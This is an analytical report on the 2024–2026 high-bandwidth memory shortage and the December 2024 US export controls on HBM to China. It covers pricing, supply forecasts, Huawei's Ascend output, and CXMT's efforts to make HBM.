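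Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13–14%. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges for HBM's share are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the rise is clear. If every cost is wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

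Memory's higher share of the cost mainly reflects the greater amount of memory in each chip. A cheap component can also hold up production. Packaging was less than a fifth of the cost when it was the tightest limit on supply.

Buyers' behaviour is better evidence that memory was scarce. SK hynix said in October 2025 that its HBM, other DRAM and flash storage chips were "virtually sold out" through 2026 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025). By May 2026, Epoch AI had noted reports that large customers had offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Customers would be unlikely to make such offers if they could simply buy more memory.

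The shift towards 8-high stacks also suggests that memory is now scarcer than packaging. *Demand Is Twice Supply* (Dong, 2026) reports that SK hynix, on its October 2026 earnings call, explained the shift as a way to get more stacks from a limited supply and so build more AI chips. A designer short of packaging slots would instead want as much memory as possible in each package. This evidence isn't conclusive, since heat and packaging yield were reportedly factors too.

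HBM prices are weaker evidence. Jishnu and Ansari reported in January 2026, in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, that analysts expected HBM prices to rise that year by 8% at Samsung, 1% at SK hynix and 22% at Micron. The forecasts for ordinary DRAM were 116%, 78% and 54%, respectively.

### How the shortage spread to ordinary DRAM

HBM and DDR5 compete for the same factories. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. HBM dies need extra area for the through-silicon vias and the wide interface, and makers lose some good dies when stacks fail.

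If a factory moves 30 of every 100 wafers from DDR5 to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 30%. Those 30 wafers produce only as many bits of HBM as ten wafers would of DDR5, so the factory's total output in bits falls by 20%. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, so few other suppliers could fill the gap when all three expanded HBM.

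AI also increased demand for ordinary memory directly, because the servers that hold AI chips also need DDR5. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, cites a projection that data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. The shortage would probably have been milder if AI servers had needed only HBM, but there is no good estimate of how much each cause contributed.

*Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the contract price of DDR5 rose more than fivefold in eleven months. A chip holding 16 gigabits cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 the following September. The figures come from Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules. Its chief executive said suppliers were not delivering the full amounts in their contracts, so the company had to buy the rest on the open market for 30–50% more. Phone and PC makers have raised prices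 or put less memory in their products.

The rise in DDR5 prices has weakened the incentive to make HBM. A 16-gigabit chip holds 2 GB, so the price of DDR5 rose from about $4.35 to $24 per GB. At Micron's ratio, HBM must sell for three times as much per GB as DDR5 to earn the same revenue per wafer, before the extra cost of stacking. That threshold rose from about $13 to $72. For comparison, Epoch AI uses a price of $12–15 per GB for HBM2E, an older generation, in late 2024. Makers would gain revenue by moving more wafers from DDR5 to HBM only if HBM prices had risen far faster than forecast in January. The HBM boom helped to create the DDR5 shortage, and the resulting high prices may now be limiting HBM production.

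### The shortage in late 2026

SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the 24.4 trillion won it reported a year earlier. Operating profit rose more than sevenfold to 83.3 trillion won, and the operating margin rose from 47% to 80%.

Ordinary memory contributed much of this growth. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) attributes the rise in revenue to sharply higher server DDR5 sales, in a quarter when HBM4 shipments were only beginning in earnest. The record margin is therefore better evidence of a general DRAM shortage than of an HBM shortage.

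SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including the main cloud companies. Evertiq reports that the agreements typically last five years and let prices follow the market within an agreed range. They cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers also pay deposits, which make cancelling more expensive.

On the October call, SK hynix said that customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, though Dong reports that the sold-out claim includes amounts still under negotiation. The company expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because new factories take years to build and each new generation of DRAM is harder to make. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports that Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years.

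### When might the shortage end?

Memory makers benefit when customers expect a shortage, because worried customers sign longer contracts and accept higher prices. On the day SK hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Team Group, which doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028, also made record profits from rising prices.

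*SK Hynix says memory shortage will last through 2030* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. The increase is in line with its forecast, but SK hynix has kept the right to change the size and timing of its investment, so the spending does not commit it to the 2030 date.

Past shortages have ended in gluts. Memory makers expand when prices are high, and their new factories open together a few years later. In early 2023, just before the AI boom, the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Herbst reports that Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and has warned that memory booms always end when new supply arrives.

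Some forecasts put the turning point well before 2030. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, more than six months earlier than the firm had previously expected. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). In late October, SK hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, which Ganglani links to investors' fears that slow data centre construction and poor returns will reduce AI spending.

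Orders may also exceed real demand. During a shortage, customers often order more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers, and cancel the excess when supply improves. Counterpoint Research warns of this double ordering for servers. SK hynix claims that demand is twice supply, and some of that demand could be double orders, though deposits and five-year contracts make this less likely for the volumes already under agreement.

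Software could reduce the memory that each user needs. In March 2026 Google publicised TurboQuant, which compresses the KV cache about sixfold, and memory makers' shares fell. The method does not shrink the model's weights. In the earlier example of an H200 serving 52 conversations, the weights and the cache use about 70 GB each, so sixfold compression would cut the total by 42%, from 140 GB to about 82 GB. Operators could then serve the same users with fewer chips, or use the freed memory for more users and longer conversations. SK hynix's revenue kept growing after the announcement, so any savings have not yet been large enough to end the shortage.

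Even if memory becomes easier to buy, advanced logic may limit the supply of AI chips next. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors use TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, but its next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nm. Epoch AI expects this to make logic a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI chip designers together. The designers can afford to bid for that capacity because logic is only about 13% of their component costs, and doubling wafer prices would raise the total by about that much. But as they buy more of TSMC's 3 nm output, less will remain to take from phone makers, and further growth will depend on new factories.

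## What have the December 2024 US export controls on HBM done to China's AI chips?

The controls cut Chinese chip designers off from legal supplies of HBM stacks, but a stockpile postponed most of the effect until 2026. By then Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, was using slower memory in many of its chips, and no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. The effect is hard to measure because HBM became scarce everywhere in the same period.

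The US has restricted exports of powerful AI processors to China since October 2022, but Huawei could still design its own processors and buy HBM from South Korea. The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024 and gave HBM exporters until 31 December to comply. The bureau wrote that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM and that the restrictions would slow Chinese efforts to produce those chips.

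### What the rule covers

The rule created an export classification, 3A090.c, for memory with a bandwidth density (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Chip designers could easily have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more small stacks, each below the limit.

Exporters need a licence to send such memory to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send it anywhere else if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The bureau presumes that it will approve applications for companies from elsewhere, such as a Korean firm with a factory in China, and refuse those for Chinese companies.

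South Korean companies make most HBM, so the rule depends on US authority over foreign-made goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims jurisdiction over certain items that companies make abroad with US technology, software or tools. Chip factories everywhere use such tools. For a related provision in the same document, the bureau presumes that making any integrated circuit involves at least one of them.

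One exemption, License Exception HBM, covers memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The exporter must be from the US or an allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip and ship directly to the site that will package it. The finished chip must generally stay below the limits for AI processors. If the packaging site does not belong to a US or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them. If that count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more.

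### Which generations qualify

The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted that the stack areas behind the 3.3 limit were unknown, but approximate dimensions are enough to show where each generation falls. SK hynix's early HBM2 measured about 7.75 by 11.87 mm, or 92 mm², and delivered 256 GB/s:

256 ÷ 92 = 2.8 GB/s per mm²

An HBM2 stack at that speed therefore needs a licence but can qualify for the exception. The result is the same for any stack area between 78 and 128 mm².

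For HBM3, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* gives a storage density of 0.16 Gb per mm², which implies an area of about 100 mm² for a 16 Gb die. The stack delivers up to 819 GB/s:

819 ÷ 100 = 8.2 GB/s per mm²

This is four times the control threshold and two and a half times the limit for the exception. The base die may be somewhat larger than the DRAM dies, but an HBM3 stack would have to cover almost 250 mm² to qualify for the exception.

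The rule also restricts HBM2E, the generation between HBM2 and HBM3, although some accounts describe it as a ban only on more advanced memory. According to the bureau, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold of 2 GB/s per mm². An HBM2E stack running at 410 GB/s would need an area above 124 mm² to qualify for the exception.

### Memory inside a finished chip

The classification excludes HBM already packaged with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. Those packages fall under the rules for AI processors instead. These rules depend mainly on total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The bureau considered them sufficient for finished chips. It was concerned about loose stacks, which Chinese companies could join to their own processors.

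*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) describes NVIDIA's H20 as a chip with more memory than the H100 but far less computing power. The HBM rule did not cover the H20, so in early 2025 a Chinese company could buy HBM3 attached to an H20 but not the same stacks for a Huawei chip. The US government stopped H20 sales that April through a separate licence requirement, then said in July that it would grant licences.

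The exclusion also created an opening for smugglers. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors, which made the packages look compliant and let buyers in China remove the memory. Patel and colleagues allege that the chip companies CoAsia and Faraday supplied HBM this way. They believe this trade stopped after they exposed it, since the companies' revenue returned to normal, but they do not rule out other channels.

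Later changes to the controls have mostly concerned processors. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider individual applications to sell China chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, while the B200, with 8,000 GB/s, does not. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant change from the presumption of denial in place for high-end AI chips since 2022. Chinese companies may therefore obtain HBM3E inside an H200, but Huawei still cannot buy HBM3E stacks separately. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, which Quartz (2026) linked to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

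The Bureau of Industry and Security's current *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* is dated February 2025. The December 2024 rule also created a temporary general licence that lets companies from outside China continue some HBM work in China, mainly for products that customers will use elsewhere. The licence expires on 31 December 2026 under its original terms.

### The stockpile

US officials had signalled the controls for about nine months, and the rule gave companies another four weeks before they had to comply. Chinese companies used this time to buy HBM. Samsung had HBM to sell because it was struggling to qualify its HBM with NVIDIA.

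Published estimates of the stockpile range from 7 million to 13 million stacks, mostly because they count different things. Patel and colleagues estimate that China received 13 million stacks in total. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date, and the remaining 1.6 million came through other suppliers or routes. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung, probably by mistake. Epoch AI refers to more than 10 million foreign stacks in its main text and uses 13 million in its calculations. These figures probably share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

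At eight stacks each, 13 million would supply about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025. That assumes that every package works and that Huawei gets every stack. Epoch AI's calculation is more cautious:

- Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB.
- By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C from this memory. With 20% of packages failing, these used about 7.6 million stacks.
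- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make about 280,000 working 910Cs.

The controls therefore did little to limit Huawei's output at first. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Huawei also had a stockpile of processor dies, including more than 2.9 million that it had obtained from TSMC in violation of earlier controls.

### Huawei's chips in 2026

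Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The researchers worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

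Only 16% of China's AI chips use Chinese HBM, and about a third still depend on foreign HBM. The smuggling estimates are speculative because Epoch AI treated unusual revenue growth at two distributors as sales of restricted memory, then converted that revenue into gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

Huawei adapted its designs to the shortage. The 950PR and the 950DT use the same processor dies, but the 950PR has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of only 1.6 TB/s. Epoch AI infers from this speed and from a purported photograph that the memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, which needs less bandwidth, and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s and suits decode. With the 70 GB model from the earlier example, the 950PR could produce at most 23 tokens a second for one user, half as many as its predecessor,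 the 910C.

Epoch AI measures total output in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and NVIDIA's expected 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of NVIDIA's. NVIDIA makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip has between six and seven times the peak speed.

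A second calculation covers only chips with Chinese HBM, because the stockpile should run out in 2026. On that basis NVIDIA's lead is far greater, but its causes change:

| NVIDIA's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The third lead is the product of the first two. Huawei's supply of HBM grows quickly in this forecast, but its processors fall further behind because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot get the machines needed for the most advanced processes. Even in 2028, the gap in memory is slightly larger than the gap in computing power per gigabyte. The gap in computing power per gigabyte depends on the assumption that NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra will carry 256 GB of memory. Reported plans range from 192 GB to 1 TB. If the chip had more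 than 256 GB, it would have less computing power per gigabyte, and a shortage of HBM would remain Huawei's main problem for longer.

Huawei compares somewhat better with NVIDIA on memory bandwidth. The total bandwidth of its chips with Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of NVIDIA's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's computing output, but not enough to catch up with NVIDIA. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be about 11% of NVIDIA's.

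### Can CXMT replace the imports?

These forecasts depend on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so it has plenty of experience with ordinary memory, but it has difficulty making HBM.

Forecasts for 2026 differed widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 chips would require about a million stacks of a larger size, not counting stacks bought by other chip designers or lost to packaging failures. AI Frontiers expected China to make 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 chips with eight stacks each if 70% of the packages work.

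The last estimate makes sense only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million stacks divided by eight, multiplied by 70%, gives 612,500 chips. Seven million individual DRAM dies would make only 875,000 8-high stacks, enough for fewer than 77,000 chips by the same calculation. With "dies" read as stacks, the forecast was more than three times as high as Patel and colleagues' forecast.

Events in 2026 support the lower estimates. In late 2025 CXMT was still making HBM2, and *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) reported that some experts expected less than 40% of its HBM3 to work until the second half of 2026. One reason was that CXMT was reportedly adopting SK hynix's bonding method, which takes years to perfect and needs a suitable moulding compound. SK hynix has an exclusive agreement with the Japanese supplier of its compound.

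CXMT's HBM3 has not reached volume production. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E instead. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. According to the report, only 20–30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and its HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests.

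CXMT could still succeed later despite a 25% yield, since analysts' estimates of Samsung's HBM3 yield in early 2024 were even lower. But at that yield, CXMT has to start almost three times as many stacks as SK hynix for each good one. It may also have little financial reason to hurry, because high DDR5 prices make ordinary memory very profitable.

The delay casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. The model assumes that it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, so CXMT would have needed substantial production by the summer. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping what it calls its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

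### Have the controls worked?

There is strong evidence that Chinese AI chipmakers are short of HBM. Reuters' sources said that the chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to increase output, and that HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. Huawei and three smaller rivals, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their AI chip prices by 20–50%. Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). According to Patel and colleagues, China asked the US to relax its HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for better access to TSMC or to chipmaking machines.

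Some of this would have happened anyway, because memory prices rose worldwide. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every processor die that China's most advanced factories could produce. Those chips would have needed at least 40 million stacks, or 640 million GB. At $15 per GB, that much HBM would have cost $9.6 billion, more than a quarter of worldwide HBM sales in 2025. Even without controls, Huawei would have had to outbid NVIDIA and others for it, so the controls probably reduced output by much less than the difference between 5 million chips and what Huawei made.

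Huawei also adapted better than Patel and colleagues predicted. They expected it to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's higher estimate depends on the 950PR, which uses slower memory. The controls seem to have reduced the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number.

Critics of the controls point to China's HBM stockpile, which gave the country more than a year of extra time. A shorter notice period would have prevented much of the stockpiling. By Patel and colleagues' figures, the stacks Samsung shipped in the last four weeks before the controls took effect would be enough for 875,000 Ascend 910C chips, more than Huawei's entire Ascend output in 2025.

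Another objection is that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. The timing only partly supports this. CXMT began developing HBM3E internally as early as 2024, Reuters' sources said, and China was already trying to build an independent chip industry. But the controls did give CXMT customers. Its HBM3E will probably cost more and perform worse than foreign products, so few Chinese designers would choose it if they could buy from SK hynix or Samsung.

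The longer-term effect depends on China's access to chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists new restrictions in December 2024 on tools for advanced packaging and for making HBM and other DRAM. But the US did not put CXMT on its Entity List, which would have required the company's US suppliers to get special licences. AI Frontiers attributes this to lobbying by Japan, whose equipment maker Tokyo Electron depends heavily on Chinese customers. CXMT also stockpiled tools in 2024, can still buy machines from Japan for etching through-silicon vias, and has Chinese alternatives from AMEC and Naura.

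According to an analysis cited in AI Frontiers, CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but will then find it harder to expand or move to newer generations. Zakaria expects the company to reach HBM4 eventually, though with a slower base die than its rivals'. HBM4E would be much harder because it needs finer DRAM and a more advanced base die, and the controls deny China the extreme ultraviolet machines that make both practical.
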